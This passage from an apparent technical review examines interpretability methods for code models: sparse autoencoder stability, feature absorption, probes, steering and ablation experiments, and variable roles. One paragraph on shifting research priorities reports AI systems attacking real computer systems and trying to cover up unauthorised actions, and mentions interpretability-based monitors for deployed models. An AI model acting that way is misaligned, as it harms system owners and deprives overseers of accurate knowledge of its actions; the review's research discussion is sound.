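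For code, this means that a feature for the token `+=` would probably turn up in an untrained model too. A feature that responds to accumulation however it is written would be much harder to explain without training. Heap and colleagues argue that average description scores fail to show the difference between what SAEs find in trained models and in random ones, not that there is no difference.

### Training again from a different starting point

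If an SAE recovers the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same hidden states should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

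Two separately trained SAEs with 32,768 features for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful.

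Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart with a similar direction in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions and used a smaller dictionary. They also compared types of SAE. In the table, "stable" features reappear in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

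| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK, which recovered the most directions in artificial data, is among the least stable types on real hidden states. If it recovered the model's own directions as well as it recovered equally common artificial ones, its runs should agree almost completely. Korznikov and colleagues also doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to real hidden states, because TopK SAEs with frozen parts did about as well as trained ones on Gemma 2. That is weaker evidence, since it relies on measures that their paper criticizes. The stability of SAEs with an L1 penalty doesn't prove recovery either, because the method can push every run towards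 the same wrong answer.

Removing stable features harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more often about spelling, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

However, unstable features can still reflect real structure, because two SAEs can find the same plane and divide it differently. One SAE might learn the three arrows from the first section, at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns arrows at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features. But the closest arrows in the two sets are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is below the cut-off of 0.7, so no feature of one SAE counts as reappearing in the other.

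Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE lay mostly in a smaller region of the space, which closely matched the corresponding region from other runs. In artificial data, directions that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. The researchers note that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

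Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise warns that an SAE can preserve a model's behaviour without having reproducible features.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared across SAEs fell sharply, although many automatic descriptions still scored well. This makes reappearance one of the more useful checks for a code feature, provided that the researcher can train a second SAE. Public dictionaries may not be enough. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similar features in two of them may partly reflect the shared start.

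### When a general feature has gaps

An SAE's feature for a general concept can fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover. This is called feature absorption, and it happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

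Code is full of such hierarchies. Every loop variable is also a name that receives a value. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, with "receives a value" along (1, 0) and "loop variable" along (0, 1). In the report's loop, `total` in `total = 0` then has the hidden state (1, 0), and `x` in `for x in items` has (1, 1). There are two ways to rebuild both exactly:

| SAE | Features active on `total` | Features active on `x` |
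|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | "receives a value" at 1 | "receives a value" at 1, "loop variable" at 1 |
| With absorption | "receives a value" at 1 | a combined feature along (0.71, 0.71) at 1.41 |

The SAE with absorption needs only one active feature for `x`, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so every common sparsity penalty is lower for it. The encoder can keep the general feature inactive on `x` by using the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for `total` and 0 for `x`.

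A researcher searching this SAE for "receives a value" would find a feature that is right whenever it is active but misses `x`, one of the three names in the loop that receive a value. The researcher might conclude that the model does not treat loop variables as receiving values, although the first number of the hidden state shows that it does. A linear probe that reads only this number would classify all three names correctly.

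*A is for Absorption* (2024) found the same pattern in a small artificial example. When a narrow concept occurred only with a general one, the general feature learned the right direction, but its encoder switched it off whenever the narrow concept was present. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this situation, so better training alone is unlikely to remove it.

Parsers make absorption easier to detect in code than in prose. A researcher can list every case that a feature misses and look up where each one falls in the syntax tree. If the misses are scattered, the feature is probably noisy. If nearly all of them are loop variables, absorption is more likely, and the researcher can then look for the feature that is active in their place.

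### Comparisons with probes and simple steering

SAE features could be useful for detecting concepts or changing behaviour even if they are not the model's own units, but Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which simpler methods did as well or better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw hidden states for more than 100 tasks. They included difficult conditions in which an SAE might help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE features performed better on some tasks, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement.

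Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the hidden states did better than classifiers built on a few SAE features, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

*AxBench*, a benchmark for detection and steering, found that prompting was the best way to steer a model. The difference between the average hidden states with and without a concept was among the best detection methods. SAEs were not competitive at either task. For code, Vasson and colleagues' study of variable roles also found that probes beat single SAE features.

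A probe predictably does better than an SAE at detection, since an SAE learns without the labels and loses part of the hidden state in reconstruction. A probe can also add several of the model's units together, as with the loop variable in the first section. Its better score therefore doesn't show that SAE features are not the model's units, but a researcher who already has labels needs a reason other than detection to use an SAE.

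Interpretability is also a poor guide to whether a feature is useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by usefulness for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the features that steered best, the correlation was about zero.

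### Matching programs and proofs across languages

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) found that SAE features clearly helped in matching a statement or program to its counterpart in another language. Some of the tasks used proof languages, in which people write mathematics for a computer to check. Given a problem in Lean 4, for example, the method has to find the same problem in Isabelle, Metamath or HOL Light.

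The method runs each text through a model, encodes the hidden states with an SAE, and averages each feature's activation over the text. It then multiplies each feature by a weight for rarity, log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of texts and n is the number in which the feature is active. With 1,000 texts, a feature that is active in 9 gets a weight of 4.6, and one that is active in 999 gets 0. Features that are active in almost every text, such as one for formal notation, therefore have little or no effect on the ranking. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted features.

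The score is the mean reciprocal rank, so if the right answers to three queries rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. "Text matching" compares words or characters directly, and the random dictionary uses the same rarity weights as the SAE.

| Task | Text matching | Hidden states | Random dictionary | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
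| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Programs, average of seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.464 |

SAE features did best on all three proof tasks, with large gains over hidden states where the notations look very different. On ordinary programs they scored slightly below text matching, and with Llama 3.1 8B they also scored below that model's hidden states (0.442 against 0.451). With both models, text matching also had the highest share of correct programs among the first six results.

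Yang and colleagues attribute this to the names in the code. Programs for the same task often use the same identifiers in every language, so comparing words already works well. For the proof tasks, the researchers had removed names and comments, leaving only the mathematics. A useful test would be to rename the variables and functions in the programs and repeat the comparison. If SAE features then did better than comparing words, they would probably be capturing what the programs do, which wasn't needed when the programs shared names.

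The random dictionary did worse than the learned features on every task. This is some evidence that not every large set of directions would work equally well, although a fully random dictionary is easier to beat than the partly trained ones of Korznikov and colleagues. The SAE features also needed the rarity weights, without which they scored only 0.095 on Metamath, below the raw hidden states.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained to match texts for retrieval, did well on the proof tasks, scoring 0.97 to 0.99, but did worse than the SAE features on programs. Yang and colleagues suspect it may have memorized the proof problems, which have been public for years.

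### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) makes this argument. Because an SAE needs no labels, its features may include something nobody thought to look for.

This is a good reply to the comparisons with probes, because in all of them the researchers had chosen the concepts beforehand. But labels for code syntax and types are easy to get, so a probe is usually the better tool for those properties. An SAE is more useful for properties without an established name, or for finding out which distinctions a model makes among kinds of bugs.

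The reply does not resolve the problems with seeds and absorption, which also affect discovery. An SAE trained with one seed may miss a concept that another finds, and absorption may keep a general feature from activating on some examples of its concept. A discovered feature is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher can label programs for the proposed concept, fit a probe, and check whether the probe can read the concept from the hidden states of new programs.

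The companies that invested most in SAEs have changed their research priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's main goal used to be to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

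One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

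These decisions are about which research is most useful for safety, so they are only indirect evidence about whether SAE features are the units a model itself uses. They do suggest that the two teams no longer expect to have a complete list of a model's features soon enough for it to help.

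## Steering and removing a direction to see whether the model uses it

A direction may have no effect on the code a model writes, even if a probe reads it accurately or it reappears as an SAE feature in every training run. Researchers test for an effect by steering along the direction, removing it, or replacing a hidden state with one from another forward pass.

### How to change a hidden state

Let h be a hidden state and d a direction of length 1. The direction can come from a probe's weights, an SAE feature, or the difference between the average hidden states with and without a property.

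```
steering:               h' = h + α d
removal:                h' = h − (h · d) d
removal from weights:   W' = W − W dᵀ d
patching:               h'(base run) = h(source run), at one token and layer
```

If d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading of h along d is 2.0. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5.0. Removal gives (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of 0. The removal formula requires d to have length 1. With (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way but is twice as long, it subtracts four times as much as it should.

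Steering usually acts at one layer, whereas removing a direction d from the weights alters every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so no layer can write along d at any token. A direction found at layer 16 may represent something else at layer 3, and the edit removes it there too.

Removing a direction sets the reading along it to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If the reading lies between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text, the model has never processed a state with a reading of 0, and its output may break for that reason alone. Setting the reading to its average, 5, also erases the information but keeps the state closer to its usual range.

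Patching needs two programs that differ in one respect. Suppose the source program contains `total += x` and the base program contains `total = x`, and each prompt asks for the final value of `total` on the list 2, 3, 4. The researcher runs both, copies the source's hidden state at the operator into the base run, and checks whether the answer moves from 4 towards 9. If the model's score for "9" minus its score for "4" is 3 in the source run, −2 in the base run and 1 after patching, the patch recovers (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 60% of the difference between the two runs.

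The copied state carries everything the source run computed at that token, so a useful control is to copy the state from a third program that also contains `total = x`. The answer should then stay at 4. The result also depends on position. Patching the last token after the final layer always recovers 100%, because the model computes its next token from that state alone. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applies patching to code with non-executable cues, such as comments and identifiers.

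### Random directions, strength and working code

Any large enough change to the hidden states will alter the output, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. They need several random directions because the effects vary. If the tested direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 99 random directions only 1% of the time. Random directions are a lenient control, since most of them don't align with anything the model uses. A stricter control uses the directions of other SAE features that are active about equally often.

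The strength α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the hidden states. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports an average length of about 430 in a model with weights compressed to four bits and about 50 in uncompressed models. An α of 60 in the compressed model and 7 in an uncompressed one are both about 14% of the average length. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) sets α as a share of the typical length, which it measures on neutral validation prompts.

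Choosing the steering strength on the test problems inflates the result. Suppose steering changes the outcome for 40 of 400 programs, and each change is equally likely to fix a program or break one. The net effect would typically be a gain or loss of about 6 programs, or 1.6 percentage points. If a researcher tries 50 independent combinations of layer and strength and reports the best, the expected gain is about 3.6 points, even though steering does nothing useful. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of correct answers to questions, avoids this reuse for the direction itself by fitting it on 200 questions and testing it on 617 others.

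Finally, the output has to remain working code. An empty file and a file of comments are both valid Python, so researchers need to run tests as well as check that the output parses. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026), one baseline puts a comment about security before the code to be completed. With StarCoder2-7B, 81.7% of the programs counted as secure, but only 19.6% passed their functional tests. The models often wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

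*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) found that adding a difference between average activations at one layer often changed which programming language or library a model used, sometimes against the prompt's instructions. Stronger steering could degrade the code. A language model judged whether the output matched the target, which does not fully measure whether the code is correct.

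### Recounting the Gemma 2 experiment

Tahimic and Cheng ran both steering and removal on Gemma 2 2B, using the SAE features from the search described earlier. They set the strengths on 10% of the MBPP problems and ran the final tests on another 40%, none of which they had used in the search. The model solved 29.9% of the test problems. The percentages they report are consistent with 388 test programs, 116 right and 272 wrong, so their results can be converted to counts.

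Steering and removal used the two features with the highest separation scores. The two with the highest t-statistics (5.09 and 5.68) served only as detectors, so these experiments don't test whether the model uses the features that best predicted its success or failure.

The detectors' scores correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Programs flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
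|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 381 of 388 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct code | 265 of 388 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng's counts do not support their conclusion that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness. The error detector flags nearly everything, so its precision is almost the same as the share of wrong programs, 0.701. It does slightly worse than a rule that calls every program wrong, while the detector for correct code does somewhat better than a rule that calls every program correct. Both detectors have an AUROC of about 0.6, so the difference in F1 comes mainly from the base rate.

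The same problem affects the paper's finding that error detection holds up, or even improves, when the model samples more randomly. F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as the temperature, which controls this randomness, increased from 0 to 1.4. Flagging every program as wrong would score 0.986 if 97% of them were wrong, so F1 may have risen only because the model failed more often.

Steering towards correct code by adding feature 11225 of layer 16 with α = 29 fixed 11 of the 272 wrong programs (4.04%) but broke 17 of the 116 right ones (14.66%), so the number of right programs fell from 116 to 110. In one of the fixed programs, the model had returned a dictionary with a zero for every character, and after steering it wrote a loop that counted the characters.

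Tahimic and Cheng chose this strength to fix as many programs as possible, without counting the ones it broke. The calibration set held only about 97 problems. If the model failed about 68 of them and steering fixed 4% of those, the choice depended on roughly three programs. A better criterion would have been the number of programs fixed minus the number broken, and the best strength might then have been zero.

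The paper reports that the correction rate was statistically significant (p < 0.001). One baseline is no steering, where the rate is exactly zero because the model writes the same program every time, so correcting even one program beats it. The other is a control feature, number 4801 of layer 1, which did not distinguish right from wrong programs. This comparison is more useful, but it uses a single feature in a different layer, where the same α may be a larger or smaller change relative to the hidden states.

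Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error, to avoid breaking correct programs. But the detector also flags 113 of the 116 correct programs, so this rule would protect only three of them from steering.

Steering towards incorrect code failed. This feature mostly promotes tokens that are variations of "eight", and at a steering strength of α = 287 the model wrote strings of 8s. Steering with the control feature at that strength also ruined the output.

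Tahimic and Cheng also found that steering towards correct code raised the share of the model's attention on the prompt's test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. They infer that successful generation depends on the tests and recommend that prompts emphasize them. This is weak evidence for the recommendation, since the steering that raised attention to the tests reduced the number of correct programs, and the steering that lowered attention to the tests produced gibberish.

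### What removing the feature broke

Tahimic and Cheng then removed the feature for correct code from the weights. This broke 97 of the 116 correct programs (83.6%), compared with 22 (19.0%) when they removed the control feature. They conclude that the feature is necessary for generating correct code.

The experiment shows that the feature matters for writing code at all. After the feature was removed, the model wrote comments or empty strings. Tahimic and Cheng note that the comments were relevant to the task, so the model had apparently processed the problem but no longer produced executable code. If the removal had affected only correctness, the model should still have written complete functions that failed their tests.

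The prompt may explain why. It ends with the comment `# Solution:`, so the model has to finish a comment and begin a line of code. The feature promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, so removing it may disrupt that step, which would ruin every program regardless of difficulty. To help separate these explanations, one could measure the pass rate among outputs that still contain a complete function, and the pass rate on trivial tasks, such as returning the argument unchanged, which hardly test the model's ability to find a correct solution.

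Removing a control feature unrelated to correctness still broke 19% of the correct programs, so a large part of the damage can come from the edit itself. With only one control, it is unclear whether 19% is typical. If removing some other unrelated features broke 70% of the programs, the 83.6% would be much weaker evidence.

Removing the feature for incorrect code fixed 6 of the 272 wrong programs, fewer than the 15 that removing the control feature fixed. Tahimic and Cheng take this as confirmation that they had not found a useful feature for incorrect code.

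### Two-way control with a single direction

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether two instruction-tuned code models write correct programs. Adding the direction turns some failing programs into passing ones, and subtracting it makes some passing programs fail.

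| | Gemma 2 experiment | Qwen2.5-Coder experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2B general model, no instruction tuning | 1.5B and 7B code models, instruction-tuned |
| Source of the direction | one SAE feature out of 425,984 | contrast between labelled examples |
| Problems | MBPP | MBPP+, which has more tests per problem |
| Adding the direction | right programs fell from 116 to 110 of 388 | pass rate rose by up to 15.6% (1.5B) and 11.0% (7B) |
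| Opposite intervention | removal from the weights broke 83.6% of right programs | subtraction lowered the pass rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7% |

In the Qwen2.5-Coder result, the gains in pass rate are better evidence that the model uses the direction than the losses from subtraction, because few disturbances raise the pass rate by a large amount. Most large disturbances lower it, as the control feature at α = 287 did in Gemma 2, so the losses are weak evidence unless random directions of the same size do less damage.

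The size of the gains depends on whether the percentages are relative or absolute. If the smaller model solved 60% of the problems, a relative gain of 15.6% would be about 9 points. The phrase "as much as" also implies that this is the best result from several settings. In the calculation above, picking the best of 50 settings gave a gain of about 3.6 points by chance alone, so even a 9-point gain would probably not be noise if the search covered roughly that many settings.

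Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. A direction computed from labelled examples can combine everything that separates right programs from wrong ones, while an SAE feature must be one of the directions the SAE learned, and the best separation score was only 0.22. Models trained for code may also represent correctness more clearly. Computing a contrast direction in Gemma 2 and steering with it on the same 388 problems would be a direct test.

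The workshop paper also reports that a direction can separate correct from incorrect programs well but still steer the model poorly. According to the paper, predicting where steering works requires a second measure, the geometric coherence of the correctness axis. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies the same question in code models that refine a whole text instead of writing from left to right. It cites an earlier study in which probe directions detected signs of hallucination but failed to correct it.

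### Restoring type predictions

Types allow a cleaner experiment than correctness because a type checker can confirm the answer. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) studied models that fill in a missing type annotation in Python or TypeScript. They started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type, then made random edits that don't change the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, renaming a type or deleting another annotation, until the model got the type wrong. In one 70-line file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

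Lucchetti and Guha computed a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for the edited programs from the average for the original ones, at the last token before the type. They added it at up to five neighbouring layers and tested it on 100 edited programs per condition, for all of which the model had predicted the wrong type. Across five models, steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript predictions for programs with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% for programs in which only types were renamed.

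In the 2024 version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha also give exact figures for a random vector. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions corrected in StarCoderBase-1B.

| Edit | Python, steering | Python, random | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 |
| Delete other annotations | 48 | 20 | 41 | 31 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
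| All edits | 36 | 16 | 51 | 11 |

Random vectors correct 10% to 31% of the predictions because Lucchetti and Guha stopped editing each program as soon as the model made a mistake. The model therefore gets many of the programs only narrowly wrong, and adding almost any vector can correct some of them. The 29% for renamed variables in TypeScript is only 3 points above the result for random vectors, though it would look like a modest success without this control. For renamed types, the effect is large and clearly due to the direction.

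A steering vector built from TypeScript programs worked almost as well on Python, correcting 85% of the wrong predictions after types were renamed. Fine-tuning the model on the same task reached about the same accuracy as steering. In the 2025 version of the paper, steering almost always did better than putting two solved examples in the prompt.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the edits fail to trigger and the vector switches back on. The vector may instead represent the difference between ordinary names and strange ones like `__tmp0`. Adding it would then make the later layers process an odd program as if it were a normal one, which could restore the prediction even if the vector contains nothing specific to types. This would also explain why the vector transfers between languages. Applying the vector to unedited programs whose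 types the model predicts incorrectly would help decide between the two explanations.

Steering tended to be less accurate when more of the model's wrong predictions still passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69 across 70 combinations of model, language and edit). When the model predicted a vague but valid type, such as `any`, or `dict` instead of `Config`, steering often failed to make it more precise. The test sets contain only wrong predictions, so these accuracies don't measure how many correct predictions steering would break, which was the main problem in Gemma 2.

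### Steering towards secure code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, directly compared probing with ablation on attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information between tokens in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs covering five types of vulnerability, with labels from CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it.

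Yan and Yao trained a probe on each head's output to separate safe from vulnerable code and kept the 256 heads with the best probes for each vulnerability. They then set the output of each of these heads to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. The probe's rank hardly predicted the effect, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02, and the head with the largest effect was never among the 60 best by probe accuracy. This is good evidence that a head can carry readable information that has little influence on the output. The correlation may be somewhat higher across all heads, because they tested only heads that already had good probes.

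The steering experiments show a similar gap between reading and steering. In eight of nine comparisons, steering with the difference of averages gave a better combined score for safety and correctness than steering with the probe's weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this pattern to a 2023 study of truthfulness.

Suppose a property shifts hidden states by (1, 1), but the second number also varies widely for unrelated reasons, such as line length. A classifier will rely mostly on the first number and learn a direction close to (1, 0). Steering along (1, 0) changes only the first number, while steering along the difference between the average states with and without the property, (1, 1), changes both.

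Safety steering often made programs less correct, so Yan and Yao added a safety direction and a correctness direction at separately chosen heads. They computed the correctness direction from pairs of safe programs in which one worked and the other didn't. The table, calculated from their results, gives the average change in percentage points from the unmodified Llama model across the five vulnerability types. The combined score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without a detected vulnerability.

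| Method | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe, correct code | −4.6 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Prompt with security hints | −25.0 | −17.6 | +1.1 |
| Safety direction at a whole layer | −13.0 | +1.8 | +11.3 |
| Safety direction, heads chosen by probe | −8.8 | +6.0 | +9.8 |
| Safety direction, heads chosen by ablation | −20.8 | −6.1 | +9.8 |
| Both directions, heads chosen by ablation | −26.1 | +7.5 | +25.5 |

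Choosing heads by ablation removed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as choosing them by probe, but it also reduced correctness enough to cancel the advantage in the combined score. The large gain came from adding the correctness direction.

Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength for each steering method on the test problems, which favours steering over the two baselines. When they chose the settings for the two-direction method on separate data, its average gain fell slightly, from 25.5 to 22.7 points. Results varied widely between vulnerability types. The score for unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, rose by 73.3 points, while the score for path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, fell by 6.9. There were only 51 to 70 test problems per type.

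The correctness figures are based on judgments by GPT-4.1, which agreed with a human on 467 of 500 programs. Unit test results, available for three of the five vulnerability types, changed in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments. For unsafe deserialization, the pass rate rose from 62.7% to 88.2%, and for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants scripts in a web page, it fell from 86.3% to 78.4%. Yan and Yao report that random directions and randomly chosen heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the two-direction method improved the combined score for all five types, by 11.8 points on average.

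Wendlinger and colleagues used a simpler method on six models. Each of their prompts contains a secure and an insecure version of a piece of code, labelled (A) and (B), followed by one of the letters as the answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the letter for the secure version and the letter for the insecure one. They computed it from 50 Python pairs and added it at the layer where it most often changed the model's choice between the two versions.

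They tested the vector on 91 code completion problems in Python and C/C++. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed both functional and security tests.

| Model | Subtracting the vector | No steering | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
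| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Adding the vector raised every model's score, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Subtracting it lowered the score in only four of the six models, so it is less clear than in the ICML paper that the vector can move the score both ways. The main comparisons do not include random vectors of the same size.

A vector computed from lettered answers might represent the letter instead of the meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by changing which letter stands for which answer while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. Wendlinger and colleagues put the secure version under each letter about half the time, which should cancel most of the letter's contribution. Their test problems also have no letters. The vector could still represent "the better option" in general. In DeepSeek-Coder, which gained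 most, it overlapped with a separate vector for functional correctness (a cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.02 in Llama 3.1). The share of DeepSeek-Coder's programs passing the functional tests alone also rose, from 80.3% to 84.4%.

The strongest baseline was constrained decoding, which uses hand-written rules to require or forbid certain keywords as the model writes. On the same problems, it scored 59.2% with Llama 3.1 and 62.4% with DeepSeek-Coder, better than steering alone. Combining it with steering gave the best results, 61.6% and 63.5%. On a second benchmark covering five programming languages, steering alone scored slightly higher than constrained decoding, 16.8% to 15.9% with Llama 3.1 and 20.1% to 19.2% with DeepSeek-Coder.

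The comparison with SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method, appears to contain an error. The row for steered Mistral lists 42.2% instead of the 48.7% in the main results, and all four numbers in that row match those of CodeLlama without steering. Using 48.7%, steering is about equal to SafeCoder on Mistral, which scored 49.0%. On CodeLlama, SafeCoder scored 25.5%, well below the unmodified model's 42.1%, so steering's large lead there is mostly due to a weak baseline.

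## A complete example: the role a variable plays in a program

Vasson and colleagues labelled the roles that variables play in code, probed for them, searched SAEs for them and tried to control them, using the same roles and largely the same models at each step. Their study shows how a weakness at one step affects the next.

### Eleven roles

The roles come from research on how people learn to program. *An Empirical Analysis of Roles of Variables in Novice-Level Procedural Programs* (Sajaniemi, 2002) found that nine roles covered 99% of the variables in 109 programs. The list later grew to eleven. Sajaniemi's *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables* defines a role by the succession of values a variable takes and how they depend on other variables, not by what the program does with them. A variable that runs through 1, 2, 3 is a stepper whether it indexes an array or only appears in debugging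 output.

| Role | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | `limit = 10` |
| Stepper | goes through predictable values | `i` in `for i in range(5)` |
| Gatherer | accumulates individual values | `total += x` |
| Most-recent holder | holds the latest of a series of unpredictable values | `line = read()` in a loop |
| Most-wanted holder | holds the best value so far | `if x > best: best = x` |
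| Walker | moves through a data structure | `node = node.next` |
| Follower | takes the old value of another variable | `prev = node`, just before `node` moves on |
| One-way flag | has two values and changes at most once | `if x < 0: seen = True` |
| Temporary | holds a value very briefly | `tmp = a` while swapping `a` and `b` |
| Container | stores elements that the program adds and removes | `queue.append(x)` |
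| Organizer | stores elements that the program only rearranges | `items.sort()` |

People can disagree about which role a variable plays. In the report's loop, `x` is a walker under Vasson and colleagues' rules because it moves through the elements of `items`. Sajaniemi's introduction uses "most-recent holder" for the current element of a list in a recursive function, and a person could reasonably apply that label to `x`.

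Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005), in *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge*, give the example of a variable that takes the values of the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A mathematician who knows the sequence may see a stepper, while a novice sees a gatherer that adds up earlier values.

The roles are not arbitrary, though. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto asked 13 professional programmers, who had never heard of the roles, to group 30 variables by similarity. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the programmers' groupings scored 0.51 against a grouping by role, 0.38 against one by place in the flow of data, and 0.19 against one by form of assignment. In an earlier experiment, computer science teachers assigned roles with 85% accuracy after a short tutorial.

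### What the rules label well and badly

Vasson and colleagues wrote one rule per role and applied the rules to a code property graph of each file. The rule for a gatherer requires a suitable numeric starting value and an update in a loop that combines the variable's old value with new data. The rule for a most-wanted holder requires either a comparison that determines whether to replace the current value or a call to `min` or `max`.

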